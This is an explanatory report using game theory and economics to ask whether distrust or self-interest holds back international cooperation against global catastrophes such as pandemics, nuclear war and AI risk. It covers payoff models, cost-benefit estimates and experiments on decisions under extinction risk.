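# Trust or self-interest: which limits cooperation against global catastrophic risks

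## Two reasons for not contributing to a shared defence

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious worldwide harm to human wellbeing, up to human extinction. Severe pandemics and nuclear war are standard examples. Almost nobody wants such a catastrophe, and governments could make several kinds less likely by acting together, but they often do less than they could.

Two common explanations are self-interest and a lack of trust. A self-interested actor cares only about its own payoff, including its own losses in a catastrophe, and may still do better by leaving prevention to others. An actor that lacks trust may be willing to do its part if the others do theirs, but doubts that they will. The difference matters in practice because reassurance is enough to persuade a government that only doubts its partners, without any payment, but won't work on one that would take advantage of a reliable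 partner.

### The case of pandemic preparedness

COVID-19 killed more than seven million people, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) count cited in Global Issues' *The race to build a pandemic-proof world* (2026). Much of the defence against the next pandemic is a public good, which benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay for it. If a laboratory in one country detects a new virus early, people everywhere gain time. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded US$499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026, according to Fletcher's *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (2026). But a government that gave the fund nothing will get the early warning too. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding.

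Sharing samples of the virus itself raises a different difficulty. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, adopted a Pandemic Agreement that WHO describes as legally binding. One annex is unfinished, and governments have committed to completing it for the May 2027 Assembly. The annex would pair rapid sharing of dangerous pathogens and their genetic data with rapid and equitable access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

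Negotiators have good reason to want the sharing of virus samples and the sharing of vaccines agreed together. Suppose a government whose doctors have found a new virus hands over a sample, and companies abroad use it to make a vaccine. If the governments of those countries keep the first doses for their own people, the country that shared the sample has given up its bargaining position for nothing. The first government therefore has a reason to hold back even if it would gladly take part in a fair exchange, while the governments with vaccine makers have a reason to take the sample and keep the doses. An observer who sees only that no exchange took place cannot tell which reason was decisive.

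### Greed and fear as payoffs

Game theory gives the two reasons exact definitions. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. Four payoffs describe what a player can get:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| Player defects | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

Greed (T − R) is what a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating when the other player cooperates. Fear (P − S) is what a player loses by cooperating instead of defecting when the other player defects. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) stress in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* that both words are labels for payoff differences and imply nothing about anyone's emotions.

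In a prisoner's dilemma both differences are positive. *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) illustrates this with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. Defecting brings 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, so greed is 1, and 2 instead of 1 if the other player defects, so fear is also 1. Each player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice.

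The stag hunt is a related game in which the obstacle to cooperation is fear rather than greed. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the payoffs as R = 4, T = 3, P = 3 and S = 0. Greed (T − R) is −1, because a hunter who expects company does worse by leaving for a hare. Fear (P − S) is large, at 3, because a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. The game has two Nash equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting hare, and both hunters prefer the first. Whether a selfish hunter should hunt stag depends on how likely the other is to do the same.

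*The strategy dynamics of collective systems* (Valencia-Romero and Grogan, 2024) classifies two-player games by whether fear and greed are positive or negative, which gives two further combinations. Greed without fear gives the game of chicken, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other defects and to defect if the other cooperates. With neither fear nor greed, cooperating is always best, so there is no dilemma.

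### What trust means

Psychologists use "trust" in at least two senses. Balliet and Van Lange report that some definitions concern confidence in what other people will do, while others concern confidence that their motives are benevolent. The psychologist Yamagishi uses "assurance" for the expectation that someone will cooperate because it is in their own interest, and "trust" for the expectation that they will do so out of goodwill.

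In the pandemic case, a government might expect another country to send vaccine doses because withholding them would badly hurt that country, or because it thinks well of the people in charge there. To calculate its expected payoff, the government needs to know only how likely the doses are to arrive. But the reason for its confidence affects how long that confidence lasts. Assurance, which rests on the other side's incentives, disappears when those incentives do, whereas a belief in someone's goodwill can survive a situation in which they would gain by cheating. In this report, trust means confidence that others will contribute, whatever their reasons. Studies of confidence in motives are identified as such.

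Trust also has to be distinguished from cooperation. Game-theoretic work has often treated a cooperative move as a trusting one. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) object that this confuses an outcome with one of its causes. If every failure to contribute counted as a failure of trust, there would be nothing left to investigate. They instead measure trust by how much an agent monitors its partner. In their model, an agent checks its partner's move every round until it has seen enough cooperation, then checks only occasionally. They treat this drop in checking as trust, and an observer can record it separately from whether anyone cooperates.

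### A test for the binding constraint

An obstacle is the binding constraint if removing it alone would change the outcome. In each of the two games above, we can test this with a player who is selfish and certain that the other will defect. The first test removes the distrust by making the player certain that the other will cooperate. The second restores the distrust and removes the self-interest by having the player count the other's payoff equally with their own.

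| | Selfish, expects defection | Selfish, expects cooperation | Counts both payoffs, expects defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defects (2 against 1) | Defects (4 against 3) | Cooperates (5 against 4) |
| Stag hunt | Defects (3 against 0) | Cooperates (4 against 3) | Defects (6 against 3) |

The behaviour in the first column is the same in both games, but the remedies are opposite. In the prisoner's dilemma, self-interest limits cooperation, so a player who is certain the other will cooperate still defects. Distrust is the limit in the stag hunt, where even a complete altruist will go after a hare if sure the other hunter has done so, because waiting for the stag alone helps nobody.

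This result assumes total distrust. Suppose instead that the hunter thinks the other has an even chance of coming. A selfish hunter still goes for the hare, because it yields 3 and the stag an expected 2. An altruist now goes for the stag, because the expected joint payoff is 5.5, compared with 4.5 for the hare. Under this milder doubt, removing either selfishness or distrust is enough to make the hunter choose the stag.

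Greed is also narrower than self-interest. Suppose a penalty cuts T in the prisoner's dilemma from 4 to 2.5. Greed is gone, since cooperating with a cooperator now yields 3, but fear is still 1, and a selfish player who expects defection still defects. The penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A selfish player who is confident that the other will cooperate would now cooperate too, whereas before the penalty that confidence was useless. A group that fixes its incentives may therefore discover a trust problem that the old incentives had hidden. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) distinguishes changing the payoffs so that cooperation needs less trust from raising each party's confidence that others will reciprocate.

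Letting the players move in turn is another way to tell the games apart. In a stag hunt it removes the difficulty, because the second hunter does best to follow after seeing the first set off after the stag, and the first, knowing this, sets off. In a prisoner's dilemma it doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this case to David Hume, who described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one who has to help first expects nothing in return and so doesn't help. Both lose their harvests, Hume wrote, "for want of mutual confidence and security". This diagnosis is a little misleading, because the farmer who has to help first is right to expect nothing. Once the other farmer's harvest is in, that farmer has no selfish reason to return the favour, so more confidence would only have led the first helper to be exploited.

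The exchange of virus samples for vaccines has the same structure, with one government sending the sample before the others supply doses. Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation*, analyse such one-sided exchanges and find that the first mover defects out of fear and the second out of greed. Persuading the first government to trust the others would secure the sample, but the doses would still not be delivered unless the second movers' incentives also changed.

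### Three classes of contribution

Most defences against catastrophe involve many actors, and the payoff from contributing can depend on how many others contribute. Let *c* be the cost of contributing, and let *B*(*k*) be the benefit that a contributor itself gets from its contribution when *k* others contribute. A selfish actor then faces one of three situations.

- The contribution is *trust-independent* if *B*(0) is at least *c*. It is worth making even if nobody else contributes.
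- It is *trust-dependent* if *B*(0) is below *c* but *B*(*k*) reaches *c* for some larger *k*. It is worth making only if enough others contribute.
- It is *unprofitable* if *B*(*k*) is below *c* for every *k*.

With two players, this gives the same classification as before. Fear is *c* − *B*(0) and greed is *c* − *B*(1). A trust-independent contribution therefore involves no fear, a trust-dependent one involves fear but no greed, and an unprofitable one involves both.

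In the public goods game, a common laboratory model, contributing is unprofitable for the individual. Each of *n* players starts with an endowment *E* and puts some amount *g* into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor *m*, larger than 1 and smaller than *n*, and divides it equally among the players. A player ends with *E* − *g* + (*m*/*n*)*G*, where *G* is the total contributed. With four players, endowments of 20 and a multiplier of 2, each unit contributed returns half a unit to the giver, so giving loses the giver money however much the others give. Yet each player ends with 40 if all four give everything, compared with 20 if no one gives.

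A lake that a single polluter would spoil is a trust-dependent case, since keeping one's own waste out of it is pointless unless everyone else does the same. Majority voting is less clear-cut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers 25 supporters of a proposal who need 13 votes to win. Each supporter has reason to vote only if exactly 12 others do, since the extra vote is futile with fewer and unnecessary with more. Too much confidence in others can therefore discourage contributions as well as too little, because members who expect the group to clear its threshold comfortably have reason to free ride.

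The volunteer's dilemma, which Raub and colleagues describe, shows the same thing in the trust-independent class. Several people witness an accident, one phone call is enough, and each would rather make the call than have nobody make it. *B*(0) therefore exceeds *c*, but *B*(*k*) drops to zero once anyone else has called. More trust does harm here, because a witness who is confident that somebody else will call does not call.

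Real catastrophes tend to combine these cases. In *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2022) name two obstacles to averting a shared disaster: no actor can prevent it alone, and each does best if the others prevent it without its help. They add that actors differ in how exposed they are to it. *B*(*k*) must therefore be defined for each actor, and the same flood barrier or disease laboratory can be trust-independent for one country and unprofitable for its neighbour.

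For selfish actors, the type of contribution should determine whether distrust or self-interest limits cooperation. Distrust should limit trust-dependent contributions, at least until the group expects to meet its threshold with room to spare. Self-interest should limit unprofitable contributions, however much actors trust one another. Trust-independent contributions should go ahead without any trust. If their total still falls short of what would be best for everyone, the cause should again be self-interest, either because each actor stops once contributing more would no longer benefit it or because each waits for another to go first.

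Some existing evidence fits this badly. Balliet and Van Lange pooled 212 estimates of the relation between trust and cooperation. They measured conflict of interest by the ratio (R − P)/(T − S), which is low when the conflict is sharp and equals 0.33 in their example above. They found that cooperation tracked trust more closely when the conflict was sharper. If people were selfish, trust should matter least in those cases, where defecting is most tempting.

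Their own explanation is that many people want to cooperate but refuse to let others exploit them. For them, a game that is a prisoner's dilemma in money is closer to a stag hunt once everything they care about is counted, so distrust could be what stops them from cooperating even in cases sorted under self-interest. But the causation may also run the other way. Orbell and Dawes, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, found that people who expect cooperation tend to infer it from their own inclination to cooperate. In that case trust and cooperation would rise together even if trust had no effect on cooperation. A correlation is consistent with both explanations, but an experiment that removes one motive and leaves the other in place can distinguish them.

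## How much protection self-interest pays for

An actor who would suffer in a catastrophe has a selfish reason to help prevent it. Suppose a contribution costs *c* and lowers the probability of the catastrophe by Δ*p*, and the actor itself would lose *L*. The contribution pays for itself if

Δ*p* × *L* ≥ *c*

If a flood would cost a household $500,000, cutting the chance of that flood by one in a thousand is worth $500 to the household on average. A self-interested household should pay up to $500 for that reduction. This calculation leaves out the neighbours' losses, which is why private and collective interests differ.

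If a catastrophe would cost the world $1,000 trillion, a $100 billion measure that lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 trillion, ten times its price. If the loss were divided equally among some number of actors, would any one of them buy the measure alone?

| Number of equal actors | Benefit to each | Would one pay $100 billion alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | Yes |
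| 2 | $500 billion | Yes |
| 10 | $100 billion | Only just |
| 200 | $5 billion | No |
| 8 billion | $125 | No |

The measure is equally good value for the world in every row. With *n* equal actors, one pays alone only if the collective benefit is at least *n* times the cost. If the actors are unequal, each one's share of the loss replaces 1/*n*, so a country that would bear 4% of the damage, roughly the American share of world population, pays alone for any measure whose benefit to the world is at least 25 times its cost. Some protection may be cheap enough to meet this demanding standard.

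### What governments could justify

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate Americans' risk of dying in a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Combining these figures gives a risk of at least 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

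The package they propose includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for unfamiliar pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

To compare lives with dollars, they use the value of a statistical life, which American agencies infer from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. If people will pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk, the value is $7 million. The US Department of Transportation's range for 2021 runs from about $7 million to $16.5 million. At the low end, the calculation goes like this:

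- A global catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, as if the whole benefit arrived at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The package's benefits therefore exceed its cost even without counting those to foreigners or future generations. If it reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, it returns more than 20 times its cost, assuming a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

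The weak point is the estimate that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It is a judgement that, in a large set of imagined worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. On the paper's cautious assumptions, the package costs more than it is worth if the true figure is below about 0.06. The pandemic measures have firmer support. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so a cut of that size would remove a fifth of the existing risk.

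A state has a self-interested reason to fund the package even though its individual citizens have none to donate. An equal tax to pay for it would cost each American about $1,210 and bring each a benefit of about $1,960, so a purely selfish citizen should vote for the tax. The same citizen should donate nothing, because each donated dollar buys $1.62 of protection for the whole country but only about five billionths of a dollar's worth for the donor. Voting for the tax also requires little trust, since the tax compels everyone else to pay.

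No government can tax the others in this way. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth $646 billion to the United States, which would therefore not buy it alone. If a partner with an equal stake split the cost, each would pay $500 billion for a benefit worth $646 billion. But each would have to expect the other to pay, so here distrust could block a purchase that both governments want.

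### Spending to reduce the risk from AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

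How much to spend depends on what the money achieves. In the model, people choose between consuming now and spending to improve their chance of surviving to consume later. If *s* is the share of income they spend on safety, the best choice satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *η* is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1% rise in spending, *δ* is the risk itself, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With *η* = 0.01, *δ* = 1% and *V* = 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of their income.

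Jones's full baseline is more favourable to spending. It assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Money could remove up to half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Because nobody knows the true parameters, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. An article in DT Next puts actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones thinks could be justified.

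Jones calls the baseline selfish because it gives no weight to future generations. But everyone in the model spends together, so each person's sacrifice is matched by everyone else's. A selfish actor deciding alone would have less reason to spend. In Jones's approximation, spending nothing is best when the effectiveness of spending multiplied by the willingness to pay is below 1. At the baseline this product is 5 × 0.6 = 3. Suppose instead that the economy in the model is made up of ten equal countries, each deciding for itself. Each country's own spending then has a tenth of the effect, so the product falls to 0.3 and each country does best to spend nothing, even though all ten together should spend 15.8% of their income.

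Trust would not get the ten countries to cooperate. In this model, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, so a country confident that the other nine will spend has even less reason to contribute. The obstacle is self-interest, and the size of the collective willingness to pay doesn't indicate whether that obstacle will go away.

Self-interest can also favour taking a risk. An actor weighs its loss from the catastrophe against its gain from the activity that might cause it. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, people would accept a 33% chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than that, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less. It rises again to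 about 25% if the AI would also halve death rates from other causes, because someone who cares only about surviving is as concerned about dying of cancer as about being killed by AI. Two equally selfish governments could therefore agree on the danger and still disagree about whether to proceed.

### When the expected loss is infinite

All these sums divide a finite benefit among several actors, but an infinite benefit would still be infinite after the division. According to the economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, the expected gain from reducing emissions is infinite if the probability of ever larger catastrophes doesn't fall faster than the losses from them grow. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, draws out a consequence that Weitzman had not discussed. If the world always gains by devoting more resources to the threat, each country should always gain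 by doing so too. Every government would then want to put its economy on a "climate war" footing whatever the others did, and there would be no cooperation problem.

As a toy example, suppose a loss of 2 has probability 1/2, a loss of 4 has probability 1/4, a loss of 8 has probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite. A measure that halves all the probabilities is worth an infinite amount, even to a single country when 200 countries share every loss equally.

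If no loss can count for more than 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, the expected loss drops to 41. Halving the probabilities is then worth 20.5 to the world but only about 0.1 to each country. The whole problem therefore returns even with a cap this high, because no country will buy the measure alone if it costs 1.

The theorem avoids such a cap by assuming that utility is unbounded, so that the loss of wellbeing grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Barrett reports the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that, for an individual, this would make the value of a statistical life infinite, which contradicts "all empirical evidence". People accept slightly more dangerous jobs for slightly higher pay, and without such choices agencies could not arrive at figures such as $7 million. The reply that the end of civilisation is worse than one's own death relies on a concern for others, so it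 can't show that a selfish actor would pay without limit.

When Barrett replaces the assumption with linear utility, the prospect of catastrophe can still justify much more caution for the world as a whole. But an uncertain threshold for catastrophe has little if any effect on what countries do separately. William Nordhaus, another economist Barrett discusses, thinks policy could avert any conceivable climate catastrophe, but only if most nations first solve the public goods problem. Countries therefore still have an incentive to free-ride even when the stakes are very large, provided they are finite.

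### The dispute over the tragedy of the commons

In a tragedy of the commons, herders ruin a shared pasture because each keeps the gain from an extra animal and shares the damage with everyone else. *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, an online discussion, opens with the argument that existential risks fit this pattern, because people value their own safety above a stranger's and so have too little incentive to protect everybody.

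One participant objects that safety from extinction is more like a lighthouse than a pasture, because one ship's use of the light takes nothing from another, whereas grass eaten by one herder's animals is gone. The usual remedy for an overused pasture, an owner who limits access, is also unavailable when nobody can be kept from benefiting. Another participant answers that the scarce resource is the amount of risky behaviour the world can tolerate, and that whoever takes a risk uses up part of it. Both comparisons seem right, the lighthouse for a government that pays for vaccine research and the pasture for one that permits dangerous experiments.

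The participants also disagree about the payoffs, which matter more than the label. One points out that a restrained herder among greedy ones loses, while someone who makes a disproportionate effort to prevent extinction still gains hugely if the effort succeeds. Another replies that this gain has to be multiplied by the probability of success, which makes the expected personal return negative, and that the best level of effort for an individual is lower than the best level for society.

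Neither participant can be right about everyone, because the answer depends on Δ*p*, *L* and *c*. The second is right about a citizen deciding whether to give a dollar to the American package above. If Shulman and Thornley's estimates hold, the first is right about the American government deciding whether to buy the whole package. With every life in the world valued at their low-end figure, the package would return more than forty times its cost globally, enough to justify the purchase for a country with 4% of the world's population.

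A further objection is that people don't agree on which existential risks are real. Herders who can all see the grass disappearing may agree to fine anyone who adds an animal, but people who think the danger is imaginary will oppose the fine. One reply in the same discussion was that such beliefs are related to people's interests: smokers and employees of tobacco companies were less likely to think smoking was dangerous. So self-interest may sometimes explain what looks like an error about risk.

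### Whether people see their own interest

Besides greed and fear, a third explanation for missing contributions is that governments and citizens can miscalculate their own interest. An actor who believes that a real risk is zero will not contribute, even if it trusts and cares about everyone. Neither reassurance nor better incentives would correct that belief.

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that rare catastrophes are especially likely to be neglected. Societies can learn from repeated floods or polluted rivers, but not from an event that has never happened or that would leave nobody to learn. Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, whereas the public usually worries more than experts about dangers people have experienced.

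Self-interest also discourages people from learning about these risks. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, argues in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that one voter has almost no influence over a global risk and so gains almost nothing by studying it. Politicians get little credit for a disaster that didn't occur. A selfish citizen who ought to vote for the $1,210 tax may therefore never learn that it is a bargain. This is another form of free riding, in which people rely on others to pay attention to the risk.

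Even people who know about a risk may think it applies mainly to others. A meta-analysis by Sandlund and colleagues, reported in Anthropocene Magazine (2026), found that people tend to rate the risks of climate change as less likely and less severe for themselves than for others. That would lower the *L* in their private sums. The risk of extinction may also weaken people's incentive to protect the future, even if they judge that risk correctly. *The Paradox of Doom* presents a model in which the risk makes people more impatient, because a future that may not arrive is worth less today.

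Single-player experiments are the clearest way to test for misjudgement, because the player has nobody to distrust or exploit. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave 157 participants 100 choices between two lotteries. The safe one paid 1p half the time and otherwise nothing. The risky one had a 47.5% chance of paying 10p, a 47.5% chance of paying nothing, and a 5% chance of making the player "extinct", after which they could earn no more.

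For 90 of the participants, extinction left previous winnings untouched. Their best strategy was to play safe for the first 56 rounds, while they had many future earnings to protect, and take the risky lottery in every later round. Only 10% of players following this strategy would survive to the end, but 23% of these participants did, so they were more cautious than was best for their earnings.

For the other 67 participants, extinction wiped out everything. The best strategy in this case is to gamble early, when there is little to lose, and become more careful as winnings accumulate. Under that strategy 67% would survive, and 57% actually did, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group this small. The participants came close to the optimal strategy even though finding it exactly requires a computer.

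A later paper on the same task, *Decision making under extinction risk*, reports less favorable results. Across three experiments, participants again chose broadly sensible strategies, but they chased losses, responded too little to the amount at stake, and neglected the future earnings they would lose to extinction. The last two errors would matter most in a real catastrophe, where nearly everything at stake lies in the future.

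The task in *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, a 2026 study, resembles paying for protection more closely than choosing between lotteries does. Over 100 rounds, players faced extinction risks of 2.5%, 5% or 10%, and each £0.02 they invested halved the risk for that round. Extinction cost them their whole bonus and all further earnings.

Suppose a player has £1 at stake, counting past and expected future earnings. Against a 10% risk, the first payment of 2p removes five percentage points and is worth 5p. The second is worth 2.5p and the third 1.25p, so the player should pay twice. Against a 2.5% risk, even the first payment is worth 1.25p, so the player should keep the money. The participants invested too much against small risks and too little against larger ones. They also failed to adjust properly as the rounds went by, and went extinct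 more often than they would have with the best strategy. Neither free riding nor distrust can explain this, because each participant was protecting only their own money.

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) tested a different skill, dividing a fixed budget. Each of its 2,072 participants divided a hypothetical $100 million among projects against three independent risks, aiming to survive all three. The chance of surviving all three is the product of the separate survival probabilities, so a small increase in one probability can help more than a large increase in another. If the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because 9% × 40% is 3.6% and 4% × 80% is 3.2%.

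Participants spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the risks they were least likely to survive. Describing the projects in terms of survival rather than disaster didn't help, nor did telling participants by what factor each project could multiply the chance of survival. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that they studied laypeople rather than policymakers, and that real projects rarely deliver the same benefit for every dollar.

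A reader responding to a forum post by Elga raised a more damaging objection. In the post's example, the initial chance of surviving all three risks was about 0.08%, whereas the reader put humanity's near-term chance of avoiding extinction close to 100%. When every risk is small, the baseline hardly matters. Cutting a 2% risk by one percentage point improves the overall chance of survival almost as much as cutting a 3% risk by one point. Neglecting the baseline would then do little harm, though spreading money evenly could still waste a lot of it. The experiment also fixed the budget in advance, so it can't show whether people would spend too little in total.

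Taken at face value, these studies don't explain why the world underspends on catastrophes. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 0.2% a year, well below the smallest risk in the investment experiment, and it was the small risks that participants overspent on. But the experimenters told participants the exact probabilities, whereas people outside the laboratory have to form their own estimates. Maier and colleagues cite research in which people who learned about rare events from experience acted as though those events were rarer than they were. Extinction is the extreme case because no one alive has experienced it.

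A planned experiment on collective decisions under extinction risk is meant to test whether such errors matter more than failures to cooperate. Its *Stage 1 Registered Report*, which sets out the design before any results, compares an individual task with a public goods game built on the same decision. The researchers also plan to test two remedies: teaching players the best strategy and letting groups coordinate by voting.

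If individuals fail as often as groups, and in the same direction, the failure can be explained without distrust or selfishness, and teaching should help more than voting. If groups do worse, the difference measures how much the need to cooperate adds to the failure. It would still not distinguish fear of exploitation from greed, because a vote that binds every member both protects contributors and stops free riders.

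## Contributions that pay even if nobody else contributes

A government that expects no help from others may still find some protective measures worth buying. Which measures are worth it depends on how separate efforts combine into protection. In a 1983 article, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two extreme cases, "weakest-link" and "best-shot" public goods. Barrett has since written about what averting a global catastrophe requires of governments. Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish*, an online essay that draws on both writers, sorts catastrophic risks by how many countries must act to prevent them.

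### Four ways to combine efforts

The benefit of cutting greenhouse gases depends on the *sum* of everyone's cuts, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the *best single effort*, because one successful mission saves everybody. Vision of Earth gives biological weapons research as an example of the *weakest effort*. If one country's programme could start a global catastrophe, the world is only as safe as its most reckless country. Some efforts have to pass a *threshold*. If each patient in an epidemic would infect three others, the epidemic dies out once more than two-thirds of people are immune. A vaccination campaign that stops short of this slows the disease without ending it.

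Suppose each actor either contributes or doesn't, and let *v* be what it gains if its contribution makes a difference.

| How efforts combine | What determines protection | Value of contributing when *k* others do |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | The total | *v*, whatever the others do |
| Best effort | The largest effort | *v* if *k* = 0, otherwise nothing |
| Weakest effort | The smallest effort | *v* if everyone else contributes, otherwise nothing |
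| Threshold of *m* contributors | Whether *m* actors contribute | *v* if *k* = *m* − 1, otherwise nothing |

Best effort is the same as a threshold of one, and weakest effort a threshold of everyone. Under the sum and best-effort rules, a contribution that costs *c* can be worth making even if nobody else contributes, provided *v* is at least *c*. Confidence that others will contribute doesn't change this under the sum rule, but it removes the reason to contribute under the best-effort rule.

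A state with suitable rockets would pay for an asteroid mission alone, because it would otherwise lose everything. According to a University of Reading research blog, Russia has indicated that it would probably "launch first, litigate second" if a dangerous asteroid appeared, even though a treaty bans nuclear explosions in space. Such a mission doesn't require governments to trust each other. But two space powers that each count on the other to act may both wait too long, like the witnesses in the volunteer's dilemma.

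Biological weapons research fits the weakest-effort rule only loosely. Suppose ten countries run such programmes, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is about 9.6%. If one country stops, the risk falls to about 8.6%, so its restraint helps even if the other nine continue. Restraint by one country would be pointless only if any single remaining programme were almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Vision of Earth expects artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology to create weakest-link risks that require every major player to take part. That may be right, but it depends on how much danger would remain after one of them stopped, which can't be determined from a list of technologies.

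A threshold can apply either to the group's total effort or to the smallest effort by any member. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, compared the two in a laboratory, with players who did not know exactly where the threshold lay. The uncertainty did more damage under the smallest-effort rule, where other players cannot make up for one who gives little.

### When assuming the worst pays

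Many real measures lie between sum and best effort. One success is enough, but any measure can fail, so a second is still worth having. For example, two neighbouring countries might each run a laboratory that looks for new viruses, and a detection by either would warn both.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, analyse a game of this kind. Each of two players chooses the probability that its own measure works, *x* for one player and *y* for the other. Both players are safe if at least one measure works, which happens with probability

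*P* = 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)

Each player values safety at *V* and pays (*c*/2)*x*² for its own measure, so extra reliability gets more expensive as the measure improves.

A player's measure matters only if the other player's measure fails, which has probability 1 − *y*. A selfish player therefore does best to choose

*x* = (*V*/*c*)(1 − *y*)

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. Take *V* = 0.5 and *c* = 1. A player who expects nothing from the other chooses 0.5. One who expects 1/3 chooses 1/3, and one who has complete faith in the other's measure chooses zero. If both have complete faith, neither does anything and both are defenceless.

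The Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to choose 1/3. Hargreaves Heap and Seven compare it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This rule interests them because people who see every interaction as a contest might apply it everywhere. In this game, the worst the other player can do is contribute nothing, so a maximin player chooses 0.5.

| | Effort of each | Chance of protection | Earnings of each |
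|---|---|---|---|
| *V* = 0.5, both assume the worst | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| *V* = 0.5, Nash equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| *V* = 0.9, both assume the worst | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| *V* = 0.9, Nash equilibrium | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

With *V* = 0.5, two maximin players, who assume the worst of each other, are safer and earn more than two Nash players. Each gets protection worth 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and pays 0.125 for it. They do better because distrust offsets free riding. A Nash player invests too little because it ignores how its measure benefits the other player. A maximin player ignores that benefit too, but it also underestimates the help it will get, so it invests more. At these values the two errors cancel exactly, and no other pair of efforts would give the players higher combined earnings.

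The advantage lasts only while each player wrongly assumes that the other will do nothing, when both in fact choose 0.5. A player who found this out would do best to cut its own effort to 0.25. Its earnings would rise to 0.28 and the other player's would fall to 0.19, which is less than either gets in the Nash equilibrium. Assuming the worst therefore harms a player whose partner knows about the assumption and exploits it. An agreement that only exchanged accurate information about each other's laboratories could leave both countries less safe.

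When *V*/*c* exceeds (√17 − 1)/4, or about 0.78, the ranking reverses and Nash players earn more than players who assume the worst. Safety is then so valuable that a player who expects no help takes an almost perfect measure. If both players do this, the second measure is mostly wasted because it rarely has anything left to prevent. With *V* = 0.9, players who assume the worst spend 0.405 each for near-certain protection, whereas Nash players spend about 0.11 each and accept a larger risk.

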